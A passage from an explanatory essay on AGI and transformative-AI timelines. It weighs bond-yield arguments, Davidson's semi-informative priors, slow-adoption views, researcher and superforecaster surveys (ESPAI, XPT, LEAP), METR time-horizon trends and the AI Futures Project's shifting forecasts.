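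Chow and colleagues answered the first objection in their original essay. A bet against long-term bonds pays off when other investors change their minds, which would probably happen before AI has transformed anything. If real rates rose by three points, a typical fund of long-dated inflation-linked bonds would lose about 60% of its value, and anyone who had bet against it would profit while money was still useful. The bet can fail if rates fall first and the investor runs out of cash to keep it open, or if catastrophe comes too suddenly for anyone to react. People who expect a sudden catastrophe could still borrow at low rates and spend the money immediately.

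This reply seems right for anyone who expects several years of visible change first. It's less convincing as a reason to trust the price, because an investor may have to wait many years and bear large losses before others agree. As evidence that investors can be perceptive, Chow and colleagues cite the shares of lithium producers, which soared in 1954 after hydrogen bomb tests in which the use of lithium was still secret. But those traders were guessing a fact about the present, whereas bond traders would have to judge an unprecedented event decades away, and most of them have no special knowledge of AI.

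### Decades of trying without success

Beckstead drew partly on a general prior that gave AGI an 8% chance of arriving by 2036. A prior is the probability a person starts from before considering the detailed evidence. This one came from *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report written for Open Philanthropy that also gave AGI a 13% chance by 2060 and a 20% chance by 2100.

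He treated AI research as a series of tries beginning in 1956, when the field is usually said to have started. Each try has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and every failure is evidence that the chance is small. A rule from the mathematician Laplace puts the chance that the next try succeeds at 1/(n + 2) after n failures and no successes. But applied to AI, this rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years.

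Davidson avoided this by choosing the chance of success on the first try separately, with the record of other ambitious research goals as a guide. He also chose how fast failures should lower the estimate. In the simplest version, with p as the chance on the first try,

P(success on the next try, after n failures) = 1 / (1/p + n)

Suppose p is 1 in 300 and each calendar year is one try. After the 65 failures from 1956 to 2020, the chance for 2021 is 1 in 365. The chance of at least one success in the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is

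1 − (364/365 × 365/366 × … × 379/380) = 1 − 364/380 ≈ 4.2%

Nobody would have expected a project this hard to succeed quickly, so 65 years of failure make little difference to the yearly chance of success. A thousand years of failure would have lowered that chance to 1 in 1,300.

Calendar years are a poor measure of effort, though, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. One of Davidson's alternatives, explained in Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors*, counts each 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI as one try. If that total grows by 10% in a year, that year counts as nearly ten tries. He did a similar calculation with the computation used to develop AI. Rapid growth in research and computation raises the probability of early arrival, which is how the central estimate can be about twice the 4.2% in the example.

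Davidson's other plausible settings gave probabilities from 1% to 18% by 2036, and his range for 2100 was 5% to 35%. Much of this spread comes from p, which is largely a matter of judgement. A reader commenting on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the method useless because there is no clear "first trial" whose probability one could estimate. That is a fair objection to treating 8% as a measurement, but the method is still useful for ruling out extreme starting points, such as near-certainty within a decade or no chance this century.

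Another reader, replying to Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, thought that the prior should favour an earlier date. If the number of people interested in AI timelines doubles at regular intervals until AGI arrives, half of all such people live during the last doubling. Anyone asking when AGI will arrive is therefore likely to be living close to its arrival. But this reasoning would have seemed just as good to researchers in 1970, who were not close to it.

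By design, the method leaves out what AI can already do. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the worked example puts the chance of it arriving in the following ten years at only 2.6%, and the figure would be the same if AI research had made no progress since 2020. The prior is therefore a sensible starting point, but a good forecast also has to take account of what AI can do now.

### Slow adoption

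A technology can take decades to change the economy after it is invented. This is the central argument of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI's full economic effects to take decades. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people will adopt gradually and can keep under control. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

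"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the slower change in how people and organisations work. Its main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they rebuilt factories around many small motors and reorganised the work, which took roughly forty years.

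Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A good exam score doesn't make it safe for a hospital to let a model diagnose patients, and developers often discover a system's failures only once it is in use. Self-driving cars had to build their safety record over many years of driving. Some knowledge also comes only from experiments on people or institutions, which faster computers can't speed up much.

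Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about transformative AI in the full sense. It does not bear directly on milestones such as HLMI, for which the survey respondents had to ignore adoption. Someone could agree with the argument and still expect AI to outperform human experts within a few years.

A large forecasting study suggests that many experts hold something like this view. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts of the US economy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy research, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public answered between October 2025 and February 2026.

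The median respondent in every group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030, but expected the economy to grow only 2.5% a year. Governments and private forecasters typically assume 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. At 2.5% an economy doubles in 28 years, compared with 35 years at 2.0% and less than three years at the 30% that Chow and colleagues assumed.

Karger and colleagues also asked what would happen if AI progress were "rapid", with systems surpassing people at many cognitive and physical tasks. Even then, the economists expected most adults to remain in the labour force. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports a median forecast of 55.0% of adults in the labour force by 2050, compared with 59.2% if progress is slow and 62.6% in 2025. The economists were considerably uncertain, with a range of 45.5% to 61.0% in the rapid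 scenario, but even the low end is far from an economy in which machines do nearly all the work.

These forecasts could also explain modest bond yields. With θ at 1, half a point of extra growth raises the real interest rate by only half a point. Investors could expect AI to match human professionals in 2030 and still accept modest yields if they thought the economy would change slowly afterwards. Interest rates are evidence about growth and survival, and only indirectly about when the technology will exist.

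People who expect faster change reply that adoption was slow in the past because it depended on people. A factory owner in 1900 had to understand electric motors, raise money, find engineers and retrain workers. AI that could do research might develop new products itself, and AI that could run a company could design the organisation around its own abilities. Such new firms would not have to persuade an existing workforce to change, and they could take customers from established firms that adapted too slowly. AI companies could also use automated researchers internally long before hospitals or courts accepted similar systems, so slow adoption elsewhere need not hold back the technology, though how much automated research would speed it up is a separate question.

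Economic history offers no direct test of this reply, because no earlier technology could manage its own introduction. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the economic effects mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they expected AI to progress at different speeds. More evidence of rapid technical progress may therefore do little to settle the disagreement. The answer probably also varies a lot between industries. A software company run by AI could grow as fast as it could rent computers and find customers, while one that built power stations would still need land, permits, materials and construction time.

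## The case for mid-century: surveys and forecasting panels

Arguments from bond yields, past technologies and slow adoption make little use of what AI researchers know about their own field. The simplest way to use this knowledge is to ask many researchers for dates, as AI Impacts does in ESPAI. XPT and LEAP add superforecasters, who mostly know less about AI but have been accurate on other subjects. The date by which these groups think AGI or HLMI is more likely than not to have arrived ranges from 2042 to the late 2070s, depending on who answers, when they answer and how the organisers define the milestone.

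### Four surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace has led all four rounds of ESPAI and describes its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Before 2023 her team invited authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to everyone whose contact details they could find, about 20,000 people. They described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" so that strong opinions about the dangers of AI would have little effect on who replied. They also paid people $50 to take part.

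Each respondent sees a random selection of the questions, so AI Impacts can cover far more than one person could answer in 15 minutes. For questions about timing, half the respondents give probabilities for fixed years and the other half give years for fixed probabilities. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the questions about HLMI, according to a passage of the survey paper quoted in thezvi's *AI Impacts Survey*.

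The table combines figures from AI Impacts, Portfolio, and Grace and colleagues.

| Round | Response rate | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Years away | Steady yearly chance that gives the same year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | above 15% | 2061 | 45 | 1.5% |
| 2022 | about 17% | 2060 | 38 | 1.8% |
| October 2023 | 15% | 2047 | 24 | 2.8% |
| December 2024 | 10% | 2042 | 18 | 3.8% |

For 2022, Portfolio gives 2059, a year earlier than Grace and colleagues. The last column makes the rounds easier to compare. Suppose HLMI has the same chance h of arriving in every year that it has not yet arrived. It then has a 50% chance of arriving within T years when

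(1 − h)^T = 0.5

With T at 24, h is 2.8%. The respondents of 2023 also gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, and a steady 2.8% a year would give 11% by then. Their average forecast is therefore close to one in which HLMI, if it has not yet arrived, has about the same chance of arriving each year. They also expected AI to progress before the 2040s. In the journal version of the 2023 results, Korzekwa and his co-authors report that respondents gave AI at least an even chance of being able to build a payment processing site by 2028, although they gave only a 10% chance to the automation of every occupation by 2037.

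The 2016 and 2022 rounds gave almost the same year for HLMI. The date then moved 13 years closer between 2022 and October 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-4 during that time. Grace's team also changed whom they invited in 2023, which could explain part of the shift. But they used the same six venues in 2024 as in 2023, and the date moved another five years closer.

All three changes were towards an earlier date. Good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they expect to choose an earlier date next year, they already have a reason to choose it now. Three changes, one of them only a single year, are too few to show that AI researchers are slow to revise their forecasts, but they make it doubtful that the same researchers would still give 2042 today. The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. At that pace it would reach zero around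 2030, though a few years of disappointing progress could just as well make it grow.

### Who didn't answer

In 2024 AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts kept 1,580 of these after removing responses from people it had invited by mistake. It defends its response rates by citing an analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median rate was 26% but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%.

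This shows that ESPAI's response rate is normal for a survey of its size, but a survey with a normal response rate can still be heavily biased. Suppose the tenth who answered give HLMI an average chance of 50% by 2042, and the nine-tenths who didn't answer would have given 30%. The average for the whole group would then be 32% by 2042, and it wouldn't reach 50% until well after that.

AI Impacts looked for differences of this kind in 2023. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely to respond as invited researchers in general, and those who responded expected HLMI earlier. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. People with a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines were 10.3% of respondents, too few to dominate the results.

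These checks can't rule out differences of opinion unrelated to background. The check most relevant to dates suggests that a more representative sample would give a slightly earlier year. So does another gap in the sample, since the survey's organisers think it has too few people from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less at the venues ESPAI draws on.

Suppose the survey missed those people altogether. If they should make up a tenth of the sample and would all give HLMI a 90% chance by 2042, including them would raise the average probability for 2042 from 50% to 54%. That would move the median year only about two years earlier, so AI researchers as a group would still be far from the AI Futures Project's dates. No improvement to the survey could show whether the minority at the leading companies is right.

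### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

Most AI researchers have no particular training in forecasting. XPT brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) and asked them to try to change each other's minds. They worked in teams, and each team wrote up its members' main arguments.

| Group | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2050 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
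| Experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |

Both groups thought AGI was very unlikely by 2030 and likely by the end of the century, but they disagreed most about the decades in between. A straight line between the figures for 2050 and 2100 reaches 50% in about 2056 for the experts and about 2077 for the superforecasters.

Discussion did little to close this gap. If the experts had simply known facts that the superforecasters didn't, exchanging arguments should have brought the groups closer together. The two groups probably weighed the same facts differently, and a few more weeks of argument wouldn't necessarily change that. One person may see recent progress in AI as strong evidence that the remaining problems will soon be solved, while another may give more weight to how many technologies have taken longer than their inventors hoped.

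The exact figures are too uncertain to rely on heavily. Only a small number of participants answered the question about AGI, so a few changes of mind could have moved either median a long way. They also all made their forecasts before GPT-4 existed.

### The panel of 2026

LEAP is a newer attempt to combine the two kinds of knowledge. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched it publicly in November 2025, the panel included 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. It also has about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first report on the project, describes monthly surveys meant to record what these groups believe and why. Unlike ESPAI, LEAP repeatedly surveys the same people, so a change in its results is more likely to reflect a change of mind.

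In the eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the panelists estimated when AGI would arrive. Converted to unconditional probabilities, the median expert's answers give about a 20% chance to each period in the table, which leaves 20% for AGI that arrives later or never.

| By the end of | Median LEAP expert, approximately | A steady 2% chance each year from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 24% |
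| 2050 | 40% | 39% |
| 2065 | 60% | 55% |
| 2099 | 80% | 77% |

The median expert thinks AGI is nearly as likely to arrive in the years before 2040 as in the decade after, and someone who gave AGI a 2% chance every year would have answered almost identically. The panelists may not have reasoned this way, but their forecast contains very little information about *when* in the next forty years AGI will arrive. A steady 2% is also about four times the yearly chance implied by Davidson's estimate of 8% by 2036. The experts' knowledge of current AI has evidently led them to much higher odds than a prior that leaves it out.

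The conversion multiplies medians, which can give the wrong result. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI arriving before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 60%. If it does arrive before 2100, they put the chance that it arrives by 2050 at 20%, 80% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 19%, 64% and 30%, with a median of 30%. The error disappears if the people who are surest of AGI also expect it soonest, because the same person then gives the median answer to both questions. That pattern seems likely, so the converted figure of 40% is probably not far off.

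The superforecasters gave the same 80% chance before 2100 and a conditional median of 2047, which implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. That is about twice the chance that the superforecasters of 2022 gave for 2050. LEAP has different members and defines AGI differently, so the comparison doesn't cleanly measure how opinions changed. But the superforecasters were far more sceptical than the experts in 2022, and by 2026 they expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts did.

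Evidence from people who answered twice supports the same conclusion. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters placed AI on the Technological Richter Scale, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The statistician Nate Silver devised this ten-level scale to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The superforecasters' average expected level for AI in 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Most people changed their answer very little, and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

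The scale provides another estimate for transformative AI. If the industrial revolution belongs with agriculture at level 9, the experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of mattering at least that much by 2040 (24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10). The superforecasters gave 31.5%. Both figures are well above the roughly 20% chance that the median expert gave AGI by 2039.

This difference may arise partly because the institute averaged the answers about impact, and a few very high probabilities can pull up an average. Some panelists may also think that AI could transform society while falling short of the best professionals in a few occupations. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the opposite order, with capable systems arriving first and large effects following decades later. Anyone who uses LEAP's date for AGI as a date for transformative AI has to choose between these views, and the panel's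 answers don't clearly support Narayanan and Kapoor's.

The next wave, in May and June 2026, concerned catastrophes, cybercrime and regulation, and the institute did not ask for new AGI dates.

### Reasons to expect a long wait

One reason to expect a late date is the belief that AGI still requires a major discovery. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports that Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Of those, 52.4% thought reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% thought current methods might be enough, and 19.4% thought they were enough.

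In the poll, 66% of the same researchers thought AGI already existed or expected it within five years (22.3% thought it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years). At least 18% of the sample must therefore have given one of these answers while also thinking that AGI requires a breakthrough. These views are compatible for anyone who expects the breakthrough soon.

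Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. That is a much lower bar than LEAP's definition, and lower still compared with HLMI. The sample is also small. The poll can't replace a new round of ESPAI, but it is a reason not to assume that most AI researchers in late 2026 expect human-level AI in the 2040s.

The forecast dates are late partly because the milestones are strict. A system that could do 95% of human tasks would be extraordinary but would still not count as HLMI, which thezvi calls "a very high bar". LEAP's experts seem to see a similar gap between impressive performance and complete coverage. Their median date for a model that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours is 2030, and the superforecasters' is 2028. Both groups expect AGI about twenty years after that,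 if it comes before 2100.

Whether that distance takes twenty years or two to cover depends greatly on how much AI can speed up AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. The interviewees agreed that AI might eventually improve itself repeatedly, but disagreed about when. Academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than company researchers were. Still, 20 of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

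Governments could also delay the date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that LEAP's experts and superforecasters saw a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Panelists who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. Those who expected a later one thought such voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary.

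Either kind of restraint affects how to read the 2050 date, because LEAP counts only commercially available systems. A company could build AGI, use it internally and keep it from customers for years. By LEAP's definition, the milestone would not yet have happened, even if the company's research with the system was already changing the world.

### The argument for trusting a large group

The best argument for the mid-century dates is that they don't depend on any one theory of AI progress. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate fails if they chose the wrong ten steps, and the AI Futures Project's forecast fails if an important trend changes. In a large survey or panel, some people extrapolate trends, some compare AI with electricity, and some rely on what they have seen in their own laboratories. If one of these approaches is badly mistaken, the others limit its effect on the group's estimate.

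Averaging also removes individual errors. In a simple model, each person's forecast differs from the truth by a shared error b plus an individual error of typical size σ. If the individual errors are independent, the average of n forecasts has

expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

If individual forecasts of HLMI were typically off by 40 years for reasons particular to each respondent, those errors would contribute only about one year to the error of the average across 1,714 respondents (40/√1,714). This is an advantage over asking a handful of prominent scientists, who could easily all lean the same way by chance.

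But a larger sample does not reduce the shared error, b. If most AI researchers read the same optimistic papers, or all underestimate the effects of automated research, their average will be wrong by the same amount whether there are 100 of them or 10,000. The 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 suggests that shared errors are large. Individual mistakes cannot move the average of a big sample that far, so apart from any effect of the new venues, the researchers must have changed their minds together.

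The case for mid-century also rests on wide uncertainty. Someone who adopts the LEAP experts' median answers gives AGI a one in five chance of arriving by 2039 and a one in five chance of not arriving this century. She would prepare for early arrival without relying on it. That seems a reasonable position for anyone without a strong reason to prefer a particular model, because confident predictions about AI have often overestimated or underestimated progress.

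AI Impacts is more modest about its own survey. It sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates. It defends the survey by arguing that governments have to guess about the future anyway when they decide whether to regulate a technology or speed it up, and that the open guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

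### What the respondents may be missing

Knowing how to train a neural network doesn't teach anyone to predict a field decades ahead. AI Impacts acknowledges that researchers' answers depend on the wording of the question and differ so much that most of them must be far from the truth. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, adds that surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Someone who expected AI to disappoint would be less likely to build a career in it, and this would make the researchers' dates too early.

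The superforecasters partly answer this objection. They have no careers in AI to justify, they are used to thinking in probabilities, and in 2026 they arrived at nearly the same dates as the experts. However, they earned their reputations on short-term questions, mostly about geopolitics, and nobody has predicted technologies twenty years ahead often enough to prove skill at it. They probably also rely on AI experts for technical facts, so the agreement between the two groups is weaker evidence than it looks.

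Critics who expect AGI sooner complain instead that most respondents have never used the most advanced systems. For example, when the eighth wave of LEAP opened in April 2026, the best measured model could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Mythos. Many panelists must have answered without knowing that the state of the art was about twice the figure they had been shown.

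But early access alone can't explain a difference of twenty years. If the companies' internal models are six months ahead of the public ones, a person who sees only the public models will be six months behind. To justify a much earlier date, insiders must have learned something about the speed of progress, such as how much their own models are helping to build the next ones. Field and colleagues found that people at the companies were less sceptical of explosive growth. That could be because of what they have learned there or because optimists are more likely to join such companies, and 25 interviews are too few to tell which.

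LEAP's panel includes people from the AI industry, but Portfolio notes that the median LEAP expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. The panel gave its dates in spring 2026, about half a year before METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. If the panelists accepted that estimate, it would bear directly on the question that divided the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed.

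## The case for arrival within a few years

People who expect transformative AI by about 2030 think most forecasters underestimate how much AI will speed up its own development. They point out that the length of the tasks AI models can complete is doubling every few months. If that continues, they expect AI to soon do all the programming at the leading AI companies, and then to plan research as well as the best human researchers. They think the faster research will produce AI that can do everyone else's work.

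METR has measured the trend in task length, but the later parts of the argument depend more on judgement. Someone who accepts the trend can still expect a long wait, for example because they think research will always need scarce computers and slow experiments.

### How METR measures task length

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model usually succeeds at tasks that take a person a few minutes and fails more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time, which is called its 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is defined the same way. Both measure how long the tasks take people, so a model with a three-hour horizon may finish a three-hour task in minutes.

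The curve has roughly the following form, where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

METR put the Mythos preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at about 3.1 hours. If the first figure is exactly 16 hours, k is about 0.85, and the same curve gives a 95% horizon of half an hour and a 99% horizon of about four minutes. These last two figures depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, but they show why a model that can often do two days' work may be unfit for a job in which mistakes have serious consequences.

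The 50% horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is about six doublings in 29 months, or one every five months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. In March 2026 METR made a correction that lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, which is equivalent to only five or six weeks of progress at four months per doubling.

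METR's current tasks are now too short to measure the best models accurately. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the figure for Mythos is only a lower bound. Adding longer tasks would be slow, because METR would have to time people on projects that take weeks or months.

### Extrapolating to a year of work

To turn the trend into a date, forecasters have to decide how long a horizon is long enough. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when AI will reach a milestone called Automated Coder (AC), the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AC requires an 80% horizon of one year of work, or about 2,000 hours.

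If h₀ is the current horizon, H the required one and D the doubling time, the wait is

T = D × log₂(H / h₀)

Going from 3.1 hours to 2,000 hours is a 645-fold increase, or about 9.3 doublings. At four months per doubling, that is 37 months, or about three years from mid-April 2026. The table shows how the date changes with the required horizon and the doubling time, counting from the same starting date.

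| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | 5.8 | September 2027 | March 2028 | August 2029 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | August 2028 | May 2029 | September 2031 |
| Three years (6,000 hours) | 10.9 | January 2029 | December 2029 | August 2032 |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | 12.7 | June 2029 | July 2030 | September 2033 |

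The main strength of the argument is that every date in the table falls before 2034, even though the required horizons differ by a factor of 120. When something doubles every few months, even a large mistake about the starting point or the end point moves the date by only a year or two. A one-year horizon would arrive as late as 2050 only if doublings took about two and a half years on average. People who expect AGI around 2050 must think that the trend will slow dramatically or that the horizon leaves out much of what AGI requires.

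The pace may also change. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months, a one-year horizon arrives in May 2028. If each takes 10% more time, it arrives in January 2031. Modellers call the accelerating version superexponential growth. Its doubling times in this example add up to no more than 40 months, however many doublings there are, so the horizon would become infinite in August 2029.

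Horizons also vary a lot with the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check is around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. On randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies, it seems to be a third to half as long as on METR's. If horizons double every four months, AI would be about 17 months ahead of METR's trend on the easily checked tasks and four to six months behind it on the companies' internal tasks.

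The same calculation applies to other occupations. If horizons in some kind of work were a hundred times shorter but doubled just as fast, that work would be only 27 months behind. But horizons may not double as fast elsewhere. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can check the answers, but they can't do this for most of what a manager or a nurse does.

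### Inside the AI Futures model

The extrapolation above stops at coding and assumes that AI doesn't affect the doubling time. The AI Futures Project built its model to deal with both problems. The model tracks *effective compute*, which is the computation used to train AI multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI becomes more capable and does more of the research that improves the algorithms.

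In the model, AI first takes over coding. At the AC milestone, people still decide what to investigate, and the company still needs computers to run experiments. Automating coding therefore speeds up research much less than it speeds up programming.

AI then acquires what the group calls *research taste*, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. One parameter compares the best researchers' taste with a typical researcher's. In August 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland both set it at 4, which means that the best researchers get about four times as much out of the same experiments. Another parameter, the "taste slope", is how quickly AI's taste improves as its general capability grows. Kokotajlo set it at 3 and Lifland at 2.3, which is one reason Kokotajlo expects faster progress after coding is automated.

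AI that is good enough at both coding and research taste is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). From then on, the pace of progress in the model depends mostly on two opposing effects. Better AI does more research, but each further improvement in algorithms is harder to find. If the first effect is stronger, progress keeps accelerating and a SAR soon produces TED-AI. If the second is stronger, the acceleration fades and the company has to wait for more chips.

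The date for AC must also be based on something observable. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, published in April 2025, used two methods, the first of which extended METR's trend. The second estimated when AI would get top scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and how long after that it could handle real work at an AI company.

By August 2026 the group preferred to base its forecasts on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, rather than on time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. Because an uplift of 1 means no help, the group assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

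Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that AC would arrive at an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so AC would arrive in May 2028. If uplift was 1.2, the top of the range METR found in a study of programmers, the same calculation gives May 2029. With an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of 3.5 months, AC would arrive in November 2027.

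The inputs come largely from people's impressions of their own work. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Kokotajlo suspected that the staff overestimate how much AI helps them, but pointed out that a constant bias would not produce such steep growth. METR thought its low figures were biased downwards, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in the study.

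The group also used revenue to estimate when AC will arrive. For every 15 points that AI has gained on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, the leading company's revenue has grown about tenfold. They extended this trend to the revenue they guessed a company with AC would earn. Kokotajlo was struck that the horizon, uplift and revenue methods all gave him almost the same date for AC. He had guessed the inputs without working out the results, which makes the agreement more impressive. Bias is still possible, because he chose all the inputs, and the group acknowledged that they might have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

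### How the authors' dates have moved

In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually until 2027, when they start to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and becomes superintelligent, or far better than people at nearly everything, by early 2028. Most of the economy is automated by about 2029.

Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, admitted in *Introducing AI 2027* that its authors only "sort of" expected this. Kokotajlo's median for the start of rapid self-improvement had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing it, and the other authors' medians were later. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

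| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Rapid self-improvement (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| Early 2026 | AC | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | around the end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

In December 2025 the group moved its dates later. The Independent reported that Kokotajlo's new estimate was "around 2030" and that the model's date for superintelligence was 2034. The April 2026 update reversed much of this. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At four months per doubling, the shorter horizon alone brings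 the date forward by about six months.

The August dates were only slightly earlier, but the group also changed what it was forecasting. Its members had never decided whether to allow for governments slowing AI down, and some had assumed governments wouldn't. They now forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically possible.

The November forecasts were for a SAR in 2027 and a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Together they imply that TED-AI would quite probably follow a SAR within months. Lifland's median forecast for a SAR had moved by about three years in three months.

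Kokotajlo's estimates for these closely related milestones moved from 2028 to 2030 and then to 2027 within twenty months. Movement in both directions is a good sign in one respect, because it suggests that forecasters aren't simply adding a year whenever a year passes. But anyone planning around dates that change this quickly should probably expect the next year of evidence to move them again.

### What changed in November 2026

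METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Even Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

They then estimated the date of a SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for SAR |
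|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the uplift that staff report for all their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

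The first four methods ignore any further acceleration from automation, so they could be too cautious. The last method includes it, using a model that simulates many futures from different parameter values. Lifland and colleagues discarded the simulations in which AI wasn't already speeding up progress by about the right amount. When they also required the speedup to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted dates became later, because most of the remaining simulations had slower growth.

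The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them use data from the same company over the same few months. Filtering can also mislead, because if the model is wrong about how research works, the few runs that match the new data may do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues tried to work out why their model had failed but couldn't reach a firm conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned of possible errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would overturn the main result.

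Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the report, published her own analysis that week, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She explained that to double the overall pace of progress, AI has to make algorithms improve perhaps two to three times as fast, because progress also comes from larger amounts of training computation.

Researchers' labour is in turn only one input to better algorithms, because they also need computers for experiments. If labour L and experimental computation C matter equally, then

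pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(L × C)

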